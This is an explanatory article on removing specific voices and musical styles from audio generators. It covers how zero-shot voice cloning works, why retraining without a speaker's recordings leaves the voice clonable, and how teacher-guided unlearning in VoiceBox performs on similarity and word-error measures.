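# Removing specific voices and musical styles from audio generators

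## How audio generators copy a voice or a style, and what removal means

Audio generators are neural networks that produce sound. Speech generators turn text into spoken words, and current ones can imitate almost anyone's voice from a recording the user supplies. Music generators turn a written description into music. Both kinds learn from very large collections of recordings. Some people object when these generators produce speech in the voice of a person who never agreed to it, or music that competes with the people whose recordings they were trained on. Removal means trying to take one voice or one body of music out of an existing generator without affecting its other abilities.

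The most familiar reason to remove a voice from an audio generator is to prevent impersonation. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) cites two American cases. In 2024 CBS News reported on a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden encouraged voters to skip the Democratic primary in New Hampshire. In 2023 The Guardian reported on a mother who got a call from her "kidnapped daughter" that turned out to be an AI scam. The paper also cites a 2025 listener study in Scientific Reports by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, for the finding that people struggle to tell generated speech from genuine recordings. Two cases are too few to show how common such fraud is. The listener study matters more, because it weakens any defence that relies on the listener noticing the fake.

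Musicians have a different complaint, which applies even when nobody is deceived. Copet, Kreuk and colleagues (2023) concede in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* that generative models can be unfair competition for artists. They trained their own model on 20,000 hours of licensed music, so licensing the recordings does not by itself answer the complaint.

### From a reference recording to new speech

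In zero-shot voice cloning, a generator produces speech in the voice of a short clip supplied with the request. This clip is called the reference recording, and in the literature it is often three seconds long. "Zero-shot" means that the network isn't trained on that speaker. Its weights don't change, and the next request can use a different voice.

Most such systems work in similar stages. Software first converts the reference recording into a compact form, because raw audio is unwieldy. At a sampling rate of 24,000 Hz, one second of sound is 24,000 numbers, each with 65,536 possible values. The generator then takes the compact reference, its transcript, and the new text, and produces the compact form of a recording in which the reference is followed by the new text. A decoder turns the result back into sound. The two main designs differ in the compact form they use and in how the network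 fills in the new speech.

### Language models over codec tokens

An audio codec is a network that compresses sound into a sequence of tokens or vectors and turns these back into sound. VALL-E, the Microsoft system introduced in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), uses a codec named EnCodec. EnCodec cuts sound into 75 frames a second and describes each frame with eight tokens, each chosen from a learned table of 1,024 entries. The first token gives a rough match to the frame, and each later token describes the error that remains after the previous ones. Early tokens therefore matter most. According to Wang and colleagues, they recover properties such as speaker identity, while later tokens add fine acoustic detail. A three-second reference recording comes to 225 frames, or 1,800 tokens.

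Once sound has this form, generating speech is similar to generating text. One network predicts the first token of each frame in order, using the tokens before it and the phonemes (speech sounds) of the text. A second network then fills in the other seven tokens in each frame, one layer at a time, for all frames at once. To clone a voice, the software puts the reference's phonemes before those of the new text and the reference's tokens at the start of the token sequence, and the networks continue from there.

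VALL-E learned to copy voices as a by-product of predicting the next token. Its first network was trained on that task with some 60,000 hours of English audiobooks from about 7,000 speakers, in crops of 10 to 20 seconds. The speaker rarely changes within a crop, so the best prediction is nearly always more of the same voice. The opening of each crop therefore acts as a prompt for the rest, and when the model is used, a new speaker's recording replaces that opening. Wang and colleagues found that an echoing room or an angry tone in the recording also carried over into the new speech.

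When they also withheld the reference clip's tokens from the first network, similarity to the speaker (a score explained below) fell from 0.585 to 0.236, although the second network still received the clip. The share of misrecognised words stayed at 5.9 per cent. In this design, the text determines the words and most of the voice comes from the clip.

Other systems were quick to adopt VALL-E's method. *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) describes tokenising, predicting and decoding as the typical design of codec-based systems. *VALL-E 2* (2024) uses the same steps but partly changes how the tokens are grouped and sampled.

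### Flow matching

Meta's *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) represents sound compactly as a mel spectrogram rather than as tokens. The spectrogram is a grid that records how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands, 100 times a second. A separate network, the vocoder, converts the finished spectrogram into sound.

The generator learns by flow matching, in which a network learns the velocity that carries random noise to a finished sample in small steps. For each training example, take the spectrogram of a real recording, x₁, a grid of random noise of the same size, x₀, and a random time t between 0 and 1. In the simple form that F5-TTS, a later system, uses, the software mixes the two:

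xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

As t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from noise to speech, and its velocity along the way is constantly x₁ − x₀. The network receives the mixture, the time, the full text, and the original recording with a stretch blanked out. It has to output the velocity. Training minimises the squared error

‖ v(xₜ, t, surrounding audio, text) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

averaged over recordings, noise and times. VoiceBox's version differs only by a tiny constant and counts the error only over the blanked stretch. When new speech is the goal there is no x₁, so the software starts from pure noise, takes the network's velocity, moves a small step in that direction, and repeats until t reaches 1. VoiceBox evaluates the network 32 times by default, though Le and colleagues report very high quality with fewer than ten evaluations.

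To clone a voice, the software treats the reference recording and the new speech as one utterance whose second part is missing, and the network generates that part to fit the audio around it. A smaller network sets how long each speech sound lasts based on the durations in the reference, so the speaker's pace can also carry over.

F5-TTS (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies this further because it needs no duration network and no alignment between sounds and frames. It pads the text with filler symbols to the length of the audio, and it estimates the length of the new speech from the number of characters in the new text relative to the reference text. Chen and colleagues trained it on about 95,000 hours of English and Chinese speech and released the code and weights. Others now build on it, including *Cross-Lingual F5-TTS* (2025), which uses it as a baseline.

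Both systems also use a technique named classifier-free guidance. During training the software sometimes withholds the reference and the text, so that the network learns to generate without them too. When a request comes in, the network runs twice at each step, once with these inputs and once without, and the software exaggerates the difference:

guided velocity = (1 + α)·v(with inputs) − α·v(without inputs)

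A larger α makes the output follow the reference and the text more closely. VoiceBox also trains on some examples in which the entire clip is blanked and only the text remains. It can therefore produce speech without a reference, in a voice that varies with the starting noise.

### Steering music with words

Copet and colleagues' MusicGen is a codec-token model. Its language model predicts tokens from a version of EnCodec that uses 50 frames a second and four tokens per frame. It predicts four tokens at each step, one from each layer, rather than finishing one frame before starting the next. Each layer is one frame behind the layer above it. Thirty seconds of music therefore takes about 1,500 steps.

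A user steers MusicGen with a prompt such as "90s rock song with a guitar riff". T5, a text encoder already trained on written language, turns the prompt into a list of vectors. Every layer of the music model uses those vectors through cross-attention, which weighs how relevant each part of the prompt is to the token being generated. The model learns to link words to sounds from its training data, in which each track has a written description and details such as genre, tempo and tags. MusicGen also uses guidance, which amplifies the prompt's effect during generation. To make this possible, Copet and colleagues dropped the description in 20 per cent of training cases.

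The user supplies the voice to be cloned with the request, but a text prompt contains no music, so a style such as nineties rock has to come from what the weights retain of the training tracks. The choice of training data should therefore matter more for a style than for a voice. The distinction is not absolute, because MusicGen also accepts a melody, which it represents as a chromagram, a chart of which notes are strong at each moment. When given the full chart, the model often reconstructed the original recording, so Copet and colleagues kept only the strongest note at each time step.

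### Three aims under one word

"Removal" can mean ending the influence of certain training data, ending the model's ability to produce a voice or style, or blocking outputs that contain it. A method that achieves one may not achieve the others.

Most early work on unlearning aimed to remove the influence of particular training data. *Speech Unlearning* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) defines the task for speech as changing a trained model so that a subset of its training data no longer influences it, without full retraining and without losing what the model learned from the rest. The subset can be individual recordings or everything from one speaker. The natural comparison is a model trained without that subset.

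Cheng and Amiri's own test shows how easily this aim can be replaced by a stronger one. They worked with recognition models, which classify speech and do not generate it, and they hold that accuracy on the removed recordings should ideally drop to chance. That makes sense for a speaker or keyword that the model should no longer recognise, but it seems wrong for single recordings. Their keyword recogniser was right on 96.1 per cent of the test set before any unlearning, so a model trained without the removed clips would presumably get most of those clips right too. A fall to chance would mean that the model had lost an ability, which is much more than losing the influence of a few files.

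Someone who fears impersonation needs the model to lose the ability to copy their voice. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) set two requirements for a speech generator changed in this way. Given a reference recording of an erased speaker, meaning a person whose voice the model should stop producing, it must speak the text in some other voice. Given a recording of a retained speaker, meaning anyone else, it must copy the voice as well as before. They add that the substitute voice should vary, because if the model merely shifted the pitch of every erased speaker, a malicious user could shift it back.

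A generator's ability to copy a voice depends little on whether the speaker was in its training data. Zero-shot generators copy speakers they were not trained on, and VALL-E's published results come entirely from such speakers. Deleting someone's files may satisfy a demand about data but still leave anyone with a three-second clip able to copy the voice. Lertpetchpun and colleagues use the term "capability erasure" for the stronger aim of removing the ability to copy the voice, to distinguish it from deleting data.

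Blocking leaves the model as it is. A filter might compare each incoming reference with a list of protected voices and refuse a match or swap in another speaker. This can work while an operator controls all access to the model. But Lertpetchpun and colleagues point out that anyone with direct access to the model can bypass the filter, and with F5-TTS that means anyone who downloads it. They make the same objection to steering, which alters the network's activations while it runs but not its weights, because users can skip that step once the weights are public.

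The same distinctions apply to music. A label could ask a developer to undo the influence of one album, to remove the model's ability to produce music in that style, or to refuse prompts that name the artist. The law treats voices, songs and styles differently, so the legal backing for these requests varies.

### How to tell whether a voice is gone

Experiments on voices rely mainly on two automatic measures. One is word error rate, which measures how closely the generated speech matches the intended text. A speech recogniser transcribes the output, and software counts the wrong, missing and added words, then divides the total by the number of words in the intended text. This measure is needed because a model could avoid sounding like an erased speaker by producing noise when given that speaker's reference recording.

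The error rate is a less reliable measure of quality. Le and colleagues report 1.9 per cent for VoiceBox and 2.2 per cent for real recordings on the same test, but this doesn't mean that VoiceBox speaks better than people do. They also warn that expressive or noisy speech is harder for a recogniser, so it can raise the rate without being bad. The rate also depends on which recogniser is used. The VoiceBox experiments use HuBERT-L, while Lertpetchpun and colleagues use Whisper in their work with the generator StyleTTS2.

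Speaker similarity measures whether two recordings have the same voice. A speaker verifier, a separate network, turns each recording into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity score can run from −1 to 1, and higher means more alike. Interpreting it requires knowing how real voices score. For their VoiceBox study, Kim and colleagues measured this with a verifier named WavLM-TDCNN, using 100 random pairs of recordings by the same speaker and 100 pairs by different speakers from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Same-speaker pairs averaged 0.66, with the middle half between 0.57 and 0.76. Different-speaker pairs averaged 0.09, with the middle half between 0.02 and 0.17. An erased voice should score in that lower range. The original VoiceBox paper reports 0.662 between its clones and their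 references, close to the same-speaker average.

These anchors vary, even for one verifier. Wang and colleagues used what Le and colleagues treat as the same verifier, also on LibriSpeech, and got 0.754 for real pairs from the same speaker. On VCTK, a collection with more varied accents, their real pairs scored only 0.546 with three-second references and 0.620 with ten-second ones. With the same change in length, the scores of VALL-E's clones on VCTK rose from 0.382 to 0.484. The length and choice of clips evidently shift scores by 0.1 or more.

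The similarity score also depends on which recording the clone is compared with. Wang and colleagues compared their clones with the reference after it had passed through the codec, so that both had the codec's distortions. Le and colleagues argue for using the original recording. On a test in which the model continues a recording from its first three seconds, VALL-E scores 0.508 against the codec-processed reference and 0.452 against the original.

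In a small test with 40 speakers, six raters gave VALL-E's copies 4.38 out of 5 for similarity to the reference, and real recordings of the same people 4.5. The verifier showed a clearer gap, with 0.580 for clones and 0.754 for real pairs, so a clone that scores low on the verifier may still convince a listener.

Changing the verifier can shift the similarity scale much further. Lertpetchpun and colleagues measure their StyleTTS2 experiments with wavlm-base-plus-sv, which builds on WavLM, the same speech network as the verifier in the VoiceBox study. In one of their control conditions, the software replaces the erased speaker's reference recording with someone else's, so the output has a different person's voice by design. Its similarity to the erased speaker is still about 0.63, and ranges from 0.61 to 0.68 across their settings.

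| | Kim and colleagues (VoiceBox) | Lertpetchpun and colleagues (StyleTTS2) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | WavLM-TDCNN | wavlm-base-plus-sv |
| Different voices | 0.09 on average | about 0.63 |
| Same voice | 0.66 on average (real pairs) | 0.85 to 0.90 (clones and their references) |

Scores from the two columns are not comparable. A score of 0.63 would mean almost complete failure to erase a voice in the VoiceBox study, but in the StyleTTS2 study it is about what a different person scores. Changes in score are not comparable either, because a drop of 0.1 is roughly a sixth of the gap between same and different voices in the VoiceBox study and about two fifths of it in the StyleTTS2 study. A fixed threshold also does not reliably show whether a voice was removed. The default for wavlm-base-plus-sv is 0.86, but the unmodified model's clones averaged 0.85 in one of the StyleTTS2 settings, which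 would count as a different speaker even before any removal.

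## Why retraining without a speaker's recordings leaves the voice clonable

Kim and colleagues tried the obvious way to remove voices from VoiceBox, which is to delete the speakers' recordings from the training data and train again. The retrained model copied those speakers almost as well as the original did. This is awkward for the field because researchers elsewhere in machine learning judge methods that need less computation against retraining.

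### Exact unlearning

Exact unlearning means producing a model that could have resulted if certain data had never been in the training set. The simplest way is to throw the model away and train a new one from scratch on the rest of the data. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) define the requirement in terms of probabilities, because training involves chance and two runs on the same data give different models. Write A for the training procedure, U for the unlearning procedure, d for the data to be removed and D for everything else. They require that

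U(A(D ∪ d), d) has the same distribution as A(D)

Training on d and then unlearning it must produce each possible model with the same probability as never training on d. Retraining from scratch meets this requirement because it leaves d out.

The same assurance is hard to get with less computation. Each update to the weights depends on all the earlier ones, so a recording used early in training affects every later update, and there is no efficient way to calculate that effect and subtract it. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the amount of retraining by splitting the data into shards, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' predictions. To delete a recording, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it. This was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a simple task, but only 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet, a large image collection, where accuracy also dropped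 by 19 percentage points before they added a remedy. The developer has to set up the shards before training, so the method can't be used on a generator that was trained without them.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, put "gold standard" in quotation marks when they discuss retraining. Retraining guarantees that the removed data is absent from the training set, but it guarantees nothing about what the model can output. They give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training set has no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey because the set includes people's own photographs of him. A voice cloning model can reproduce a speaker even when its training data contains no trace of them.

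### Ten speakers taken out of VoiceBox

Kim and colleagues trained their own copy of VoiceBox on LibriHeavy, which holds about 50,000 hours of English speech from some 7,000 speakers. They then chose ten speakers for removal, at random from those with a middling amount of audio (between about 7 and 77 minutes). The ten averaged 20 minutes each, for a total of a little over three hours, or less than 0.01% of the collection.

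For exact unlearning, they trained a new model from scratch with the same settings but without the ten speakers. They also tested fine-tuning on retained data, which takes less compute. This meant training the original model for another 145,000 steps on everyone except the ten, which might let the influence of the missing recordings fade. They gave each model three-second clips of the ten speakers and measured how closely the output matched the voice. They ran the same test with speakers from LibriSpeech, none of whom appear in LibriHeavy. The last two rows of the table are for methods discussed below.

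| Model | Similarity, erased speakers | Similarity, speakers outside the training data | Word error rate, erased speakers (%) | Word error rate, speakers outside the training data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Exact unlearning | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Negative gradient | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
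| Selective KL divergence | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2 | 5.2 |

Exact unlearning lowered the clones' similarity to the ten speakers by 0.021. Recordings of two different people have an average similarity of 0.09 with this verifier, so retraining moved the clones about 3 per cent of the way towards a stranger's voice. They still scored above 0.66, the average for two real recordings of the same person.

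The original model scores 0.059 higher on the ten speakers than on the outsiders, but training on the ten speakers' recordings accounts for only about 0.015 of that gap. The retrained model had none of those recordings and still scores 0.044 higher on the ten, probably because their clips are easier to copy or easier for the verifier to match. Other results in the same paper also suggest that the choice of recordings matters more than whether the speaker was in the training set. One speaker from LibriTTS, another collection, scored 0.678 with the original model despite not being in its training data. When Kim and colleagues trained a separate VoiceBox on LibriTTS, ten of its own training speakers scored 0.503, well below the 0.610 for outsiders.

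Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may also be partly chance. The fine-tuned model scored lower on the ten speakers than the retrained one did, although only the fine-tuned model had ever trained on their recordings. Kim and colleagues report scores for a single model of each kind, whereas Bourtoule and colleagues' definition concerns the whole range of models that training could produce. Kim and colleagues' significance test doesn't show whether these small differences are real, because it compares all the methods at once, including the two that wrecked the model. But even if the true drop from deleting the recordings were three times as large, the voices would still be easy to clone.

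F5-TTS gave much the same result. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, chose ten speakers from its training data and fine-tuned the model on the others, which took 52 hours on two graphics processors. Similarity to the ten went from 0.657 to 0.656. Similarity to LibriSpeech speakers, who were not in the training data, fell more, from 0.678 to 0.654. This is a weaker test than the one on VoiceBox, because Lee and colleagues did not retrain from scratch, so some influence of the ten speakers could have remained in the weights. Training on those speakers had probably done little to help the model copy them, though. The unmodified F5-TTS scored 0.668 on ten speakers who were not in its training data, slightly more than on the ten who were, and Lertpetchpun and colleagues likewise found that an unmodified StyleTTS2 copies both groups about equally well. Lee and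 colleagues used a different verifier, so their scores aren't comparable with those for VoiceBox.

### The voice arrives with the request

The most likely explanation is that VoiceBox learns a general mapping from a reference recording to more speech in the same voice. Each speaker in the training data is one example of that mapping, so removing ten of the 7,000 barely changes it. The model takes the particular voice as an input, so when a user uploads a clip of an erased speaker, the clip supplies the pitch, timbre and accent that the deletion was supposed to remove.

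Withholding the speaker's training recordings from VoiceBox lowered similarity by 3 per cent, whereas withholding the reference clip from the first network of VALL-E, which has a different design, lowered it by 60 per cent.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, describe the same weakness in language models. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger. The model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", and it needs some of these to reason about zebras. A user can therefore describe a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. If M is the original model, M′ the model after unlearning and X the removed material, their claim is that

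M′(prompt + X) ≈ M(X)

The paper supports this with illustrations like the tiger and reports no experiment, so the VoiceBox control is better evidence for the general point. Voice cloning is also an easier case for the attacker. An ordinary request is enough because it already includes a reference recording, whereas someone using a language model has to work out what description will bring the missing concept back.

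Deleting training data can sometimes remove an ability from a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text on dual-use biology (knowledge that could also help someone build a weapon) out of a language model's training data. The resulting models did poorly on tests of that knowledge, were otherwise unaffected, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to put the knowledge back. But this filter targeted a whole subject. To remove voice cloning the same way, a developer would have to delete almost every recording of one person talking, because almost any such recording teaches the network to continue a voice.

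A generator trained without any speakers of a rare accent might copy that accent badly. The VoiceBox experiment can't rule this out, because it removed ten speakers at random from a very large pool. Even if leaving out every speaker with the accent prevented cloning, it would make the generator worse for everyone who has the accent.

### Training against the recordings

If leaving a speaker's recordings out of training does so little to prevent cloning, a developer could instead use them to train the model not to reproduce the voice. Kim and colleagues tested two standard methods of this kind.

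The negative gradient method, also called gradient ascent, flips the sign of ordinary training. Let θ be the weights, L the model's error on the erased speakers' recordings and η a small step size:

ordinary training: θ ← θ − η·∇L

negative gradient: θ ← θ + η·∇L

Each training step makes the model worse at reproducing the erased speakers' recordings. Kim and colleagues used only those recordings for this method, so nothing in the training preserved the model's ability to reproduce other voices.

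The selective KL method adds that protection. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, and trains a second copy, the student. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and has no upper limit. Training minimises

λ·KL(teacher ‖ student), given a retained speaker − (1 − λ)·KL(teacher ‖ student), given an erased speaker

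so the student should match the teacher on retained speakers and differ from it on erased ones. Kim and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which weights the two parts equally.

Both methods train the model to increase a quantity that has no upper limit. VoiceBox's training error is a squared distance, which can grow forever. KL divergence can too. For two bell curves of equal width σ, it is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Moving the output further always improves the score, so training has no natural stopping point. Kim and colleagues report that the gradients for the erased speakers became unbounded and the model failed. They used the smallest of the several learning rates they had tried, a ten-thousandth of the rate in the original training.

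The error also covers the whole spectrogram, so garbling the words increases it just as changing the voice does. The scores fit this. After negative gradient training, similarity to the erased speakers was 0.402, far too high to count as a different voice, while similarity to outsiders had fallen almost as low, to 0.437. With the KL method, similarity to the erased speakers was 0.179, close to what two different people score, but the word error rate for those speakers was 47.2 per cent. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to produce inaudible noise when given an erased speaker's clip, and they blame the way voice and words are entangled inside the model. "Noise" is probably too strong for some of the clips, since the error rate suggests that the recogniser still got about half the words right. The method also didn't protect other speakers well, as their similarity fell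 from 0.649 to 0.408.

A version with a cap on the loss might do less damage, but it would still lack a target, because both methods penalise the old output without specifying what the model should produce instead. Kim and colleagues' own method, teacher-guided unlearning, sets the right words in a random voice as the target. It reached a similarity of 0.169 with a word error rate of 2.4 per cent.

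### What a deletion request can still achieve

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Researchers often assume this right extends to models trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues say this is still under debate.

If a person objects to a company using their recordings without consent, retraining without those recordings addresses the objection directly. The recordings no longer contribute to the product, and the model can't repeat memorised passages from them. Bogen and colleagues suggest that it may not matter then what the model can still produce.

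Retraining without a speaker's recordings requires finding all of them. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photographs should cover family pictures or those with the person in the background. Speech collections pose similar problems, since a speaker's voice can be in an interview filed under the host's name.

Deleting a speaker's recordings from the training data does very little to protect them from impersonation. Lee and colleagues expect most removal requests to come from people who were never in the training data and so have nothing to delete.

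A request to delete a speaker's recordings can conflict with a request to block the speaker's voice. Negative gradient, selective KL and teacher-guided unlearning all train on recordings of the speaker being erased. A developer who has already deleted them would have to ask the person for new ones before using any of these methods.

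## Training VoiceBox to answer an erased voice with a random one

Kim and colleagues designed teacher-guided unlearning to give VoiceBox the target that negative gradient and selective KL lacked. Given a clip of an erased speaker, the model learns to speak the requested words in the kind of voice it would use without a clip. It should still copy the voice in anyone else's clip.

### A target made by the original model

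The method changes the target in VoiceBox's flow-matching loss. As before, x₁ is the spectrogram of a real recording and x₀ is random noise. Let y be the speech sound in each frame, and m a mask that is 1 on the blanked frames and 0 on the rest. The audio left for the network to see is c = (1 − m) ⊙ x₁, where ⊙ means multiplying frame by frame. With VoiceBox's tiny constant σ (typically 0.00001) written out, the mixture of noise and speech is

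xₜ = (1 − (1 − σ)t)·x₀ + t·x₁

With θ for the network's weights, training minimises

‖ m ⊙ [ (x₁ − (1 − σ)x₀) − v(xₜ, t, y, c; θ) ] ‖²

averaged over recordings, masks, noise and times. This is the form Le and colleagues gave it. Kim and colleagues print the mask over the true velocity only, which would also train the network to output zero on the frames that are not blanked. That is probably a slip in the notation, since they otherwise follow the original set-up.

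For a retained speaker, teacher-guided unlearning keeps this loss as it is. For an erased speaker it replaces the target, in four steps:

1. The software takes a recording of the erased speaker, x_f, and its frame-by-frame speech sounds, y.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, generates speech from y alone, with no audio to imitate. Call the result x̄.
3. The software blanks part of x_f and passes the rest, c_f = (1 − m) ⊙ x_f, to the student, a second copy of the original model whose weights θ′ can change.
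4. The student has to fill the gap as if the recording had been x̄.

The loss for erased speakers is therefore

‖ m ⊙ [ (x̄ − (1 − σ)x₀) − v(x̄ₜ, t, y, c_f; θ′) ] ‖²

where x̄ₜ mixes noise with x̄ in the same way as before. Apart from the timing of the speech sounds, nothing in the target depends on the erased speaker, so the student does best by ignoring the voice in the clip.

Step 2 relies on VoiceBox's ability to speak without a reference, which comes from the 30 per cent of training cases in which Le and colleagues blanked the whole recording. Each target starts from fresh noise, so each has a different voice. Flow matching learns the whole spread of possible outputs, and the starting noise determines which one is produced, so the student doesn't average the voices together. A user who submits an erased speaker's clip several times should hear several different voices.

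Using the teacher also solves a data problem. Training a model to switch voices this way requires pairs of recordings in which two people say the same words with the same timing. Kim and colleagues note in their conference slides that such pairs do not exist naturally. The teacher can make the missing recording in each pair because it works from the same y as the real one.

The random voice may still talk at the erased speaker's pace, because Kim and colleagues describe no change to the network that sets the length of each speech sound.

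The word "unlearning" is also a little misleading. The student can switch voices for the erased speakers only if it can distinguish them from everyone else, including people who sound like them. So the student's weights have to contain something like a detector for the erased voices, which the original model didn't need.

### How much weight the erased speakers get

The full loss adds the two parts:

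L = λ·L(retained) + (1 − λ)·L(erased), with λ = 0.2

Kim and colleagues also report drawing samples from the erased speakers with a probability of 20 per cent in each batch. The two numbers could be related in at least three ways, and it isn't obvious which is correct.

If the software averages each loss over its own recordings and then applies the formula, the erased speakers supply a fifth of the recordings but four fifths of the training signal, so each of their recordings counts 16 times as much as a retained speaker's. If the software multiplies each recording's error by its weight and then averages over the whole batch, the two groups count equally, because 0.2 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 0.2. If the 0.2 only describes the sampling and no further weighting is applied, the erased speakers supply a fifth of the signal and the formula has λ on the wrong term.

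A literal reading of the formula supports the four fifths. Anyone repeating the experiment needs to know the correct figure, because it determines how much weight training gives to removing the chosen voices and to preserving everyone else's. The released code, which Lee and colleagues used for their versions on F5-TTS, should show which figure is correct.

### Why the substitute voice is random

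Kim and colleagues point out that a user could reverse a pitch shift. This is a good argument against any substitute made from the erased voice, but a weaker one against using a single stock voice for all erased speakers, because that voice would contain no information about them to recover.

A stock voice might also resemble a real person, who would then be heard in place of everyone on the list. Users would recognize the stock voice immediately and know that the speaker in the clip had asked for removal. A random voice reveals this too, though less directly, because a user can run the same clip twice and notice that the speaker changes.

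The practical case for random voices seems stronger. The teacher already produces them, with the right words and timing, so the developer doesn't have to choose a stock voice or record anyone.

### The cheaper variant

Kim and colleagues also tried sample-guided unlearning, which needs no teacher. They join a recording of an erased speaker to one of a randomly chosen retained speaker, join the matching texts, and blank out all of the retained speaker's part. The network is trained to fill in the retained speaker's original speech, so it learns to follow an erased voice with a different one.

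The sample-guided method takes much less computing because the teacher-guided method must evaluate the original network 32 times to make each target before the training step can begin. On F5-TTS, Lee and colleagues needed 430 hours on two graphics processors for the teacher-guided method and 48 hours for the sample-guided one.

However, sample-guided unlearning harms the model's performance on retained speakers more. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the position of the gap. In normal VoiceBox training, the gap can have audio on both sides, and the network uses both. In sample-guided unlearning, the gap has audio on only one side, and that audio comes from a different person. Blanking a stretch in the middle of the joined recording would not help, because the network might then learn unnatural speech from the mismatch between the two speakers' tempo and rhythm.

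That would explain clumsy speech better than a failure to copy retained voices, and the speech is not especially clumsy. Another explanation is that a cloning request has the same layout as these training examples, with a finished clip on one side and a gap on the other. The network may partly learn to change the voice whenever the input has that layout, whoever is speaking. Nobody has tested this, but it fits the scores below. In the teacher-guided method, the gap falls in the same places for erased and retained speakers, so the layout does not indicate whether to change the voice.

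### Similarity and word errors

The main experiment used the ten speakers from the retraining test, with about 15 minutes of each person's speech for training and five minutes for evaluation. The retained speakers in the table are the LibriSpeech speakers from the same test.

| Model | Similarity, erased speakers | Similarity, retained speakers | Word error rate, erased (%) | Word error rate, retained (%) |
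|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Sample-guided | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Real recordings | – | – | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Teacher-guided unlearning reduced similarity to the erased speakers from 0.708 to 0.169, just below 0.17, the top of the usual range for two different people. Similarity to retained speakers fell by less than 3 per cent. Sample-guided unlearning removed the voices almost as well but reduced similarity to retained speakers by about a fifth.

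Word error rates rose slightly, but the increase may not be meaningful. Kim and colleagues report the unmodified model's error rate on LibriSpeech as 2.1 per cent in one experiment and 2.7 in another, a bigger difference than the one between the unmodified and teacher-guided models.

The output's similarity to erased speakers also depends on the guidance strength α, which anyone running the model can change. The main results use α = 0.7. With guidance switched off, similarity to erased speakers rose to 0.265 and similarity to retained speakers fell to 0.552. A similarity of 0.265 is far below that of a clone but above the usual range for strangers, so the student still uses the clip to some extent.

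Within the first tenth of the training steps, similarity to the erased speakers fell sharply, and similarity to the retained speakers fell with it. The rest of the training raised similarity to the retained speakers again, so a developer who stopped as soon as the erased voices were gone would have a model that was worse at reproducing everyone else's.

The model also became slightly worse at other tasks. When Kim and colleagues used it to regenerate the noisy half of a recording, the repaired speech's similarity to the speaker fell from 0.666 to 0.641. They also measured how far the model's voices were from real speech when it worked from text alone. Their measure was the Fréchet speech distance, which compares the overall spread of two sets of recordings. The distance rose from 170.2 to 177.8. Two halves of a real collection score 164.4. They attributed the lost variety to forgetting the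 speakers. Ten people out of 7,000 seem too few to explain it, and a general drift in the weights over 145,000 extra steps is at least as plausible.

### One speaker, ten speakers and an outsider

Kim and colleagues repeated the removal with one of the ten speakers, with three of them, and then with one speaker from LibriTTS who was not in the model's training data.

| Speakers removed | Teacher-guided, erased | Teacher-guided, retained | Sample-guided, erased | Sample-guided, retained |
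|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.164 | 0.624 | 0.173 | 0.586 |
| 3 | 0.159 | 0.626 | 0.209 | 0.566 |
| 10 | 0.169 | 0.631 | 0.194 | 0.523 |
| 1 from outside the training data | 0.186 | 0.630 | 0.157 | 0.602 |

Teacher-guided unlearning appears to work equally well for one speaker and for ten, but the comparison is not quite fair because the runs seem to have differed in length. Kim and colleagues give 145,000 steps for the main experiment and 10,000 for the one that varied the number of speakers. The scores for ten speakers are identical in both, so they probably come from the longer run. The extra training could have repaired, and so hidden, damage from removing more speakers. It could also have caused some of the sample-guided method's decline.

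A second experiment suggests that removing speakers may harm retained voices more than the main experiment showed. Kim and colleagues removed ten speakers, in 10,000 steps, from the VoiceBox model they had trained on LibriTTS. Similarity to those speakers fell from 0.503 to 0.184, but similarity to retained speakers also fell, from 0.610 to 0.548. That is a drop of about 10 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent in the main experiment. The training collection differed as well, so the number of speakers may not explain the larger drop.

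The result for the outsider matters because most people who ask for removal may also be outsiders. Similarity fell from 0.678 to 0.186, while the word error rate rose only from 5.1 to 5.3 per cent. This test suggests that earlier methods of this kind can handle such people, at least for one speaker, although Lee and colleagues write that they cannot. The developer still needs recordings of the person and has to retrain the model.

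### What 25 listeners heard

Kim and colleagues also asked 25 people to rate the speech. The listeners were 20 to 45 years old, had no expertise in audio and each spent less than ten minutes on the task. They scored how similar the speakers in a pair of clips were, from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("very similar").

| Speech compared with the reference | Erased speakers | Retained speakers |
|---|---|---|
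| Original model | 4.44 | 4.47 |
| Sample-guided | 1.45 | 3.12 |
| Teacher-guided | 1.28 | 4.67 |
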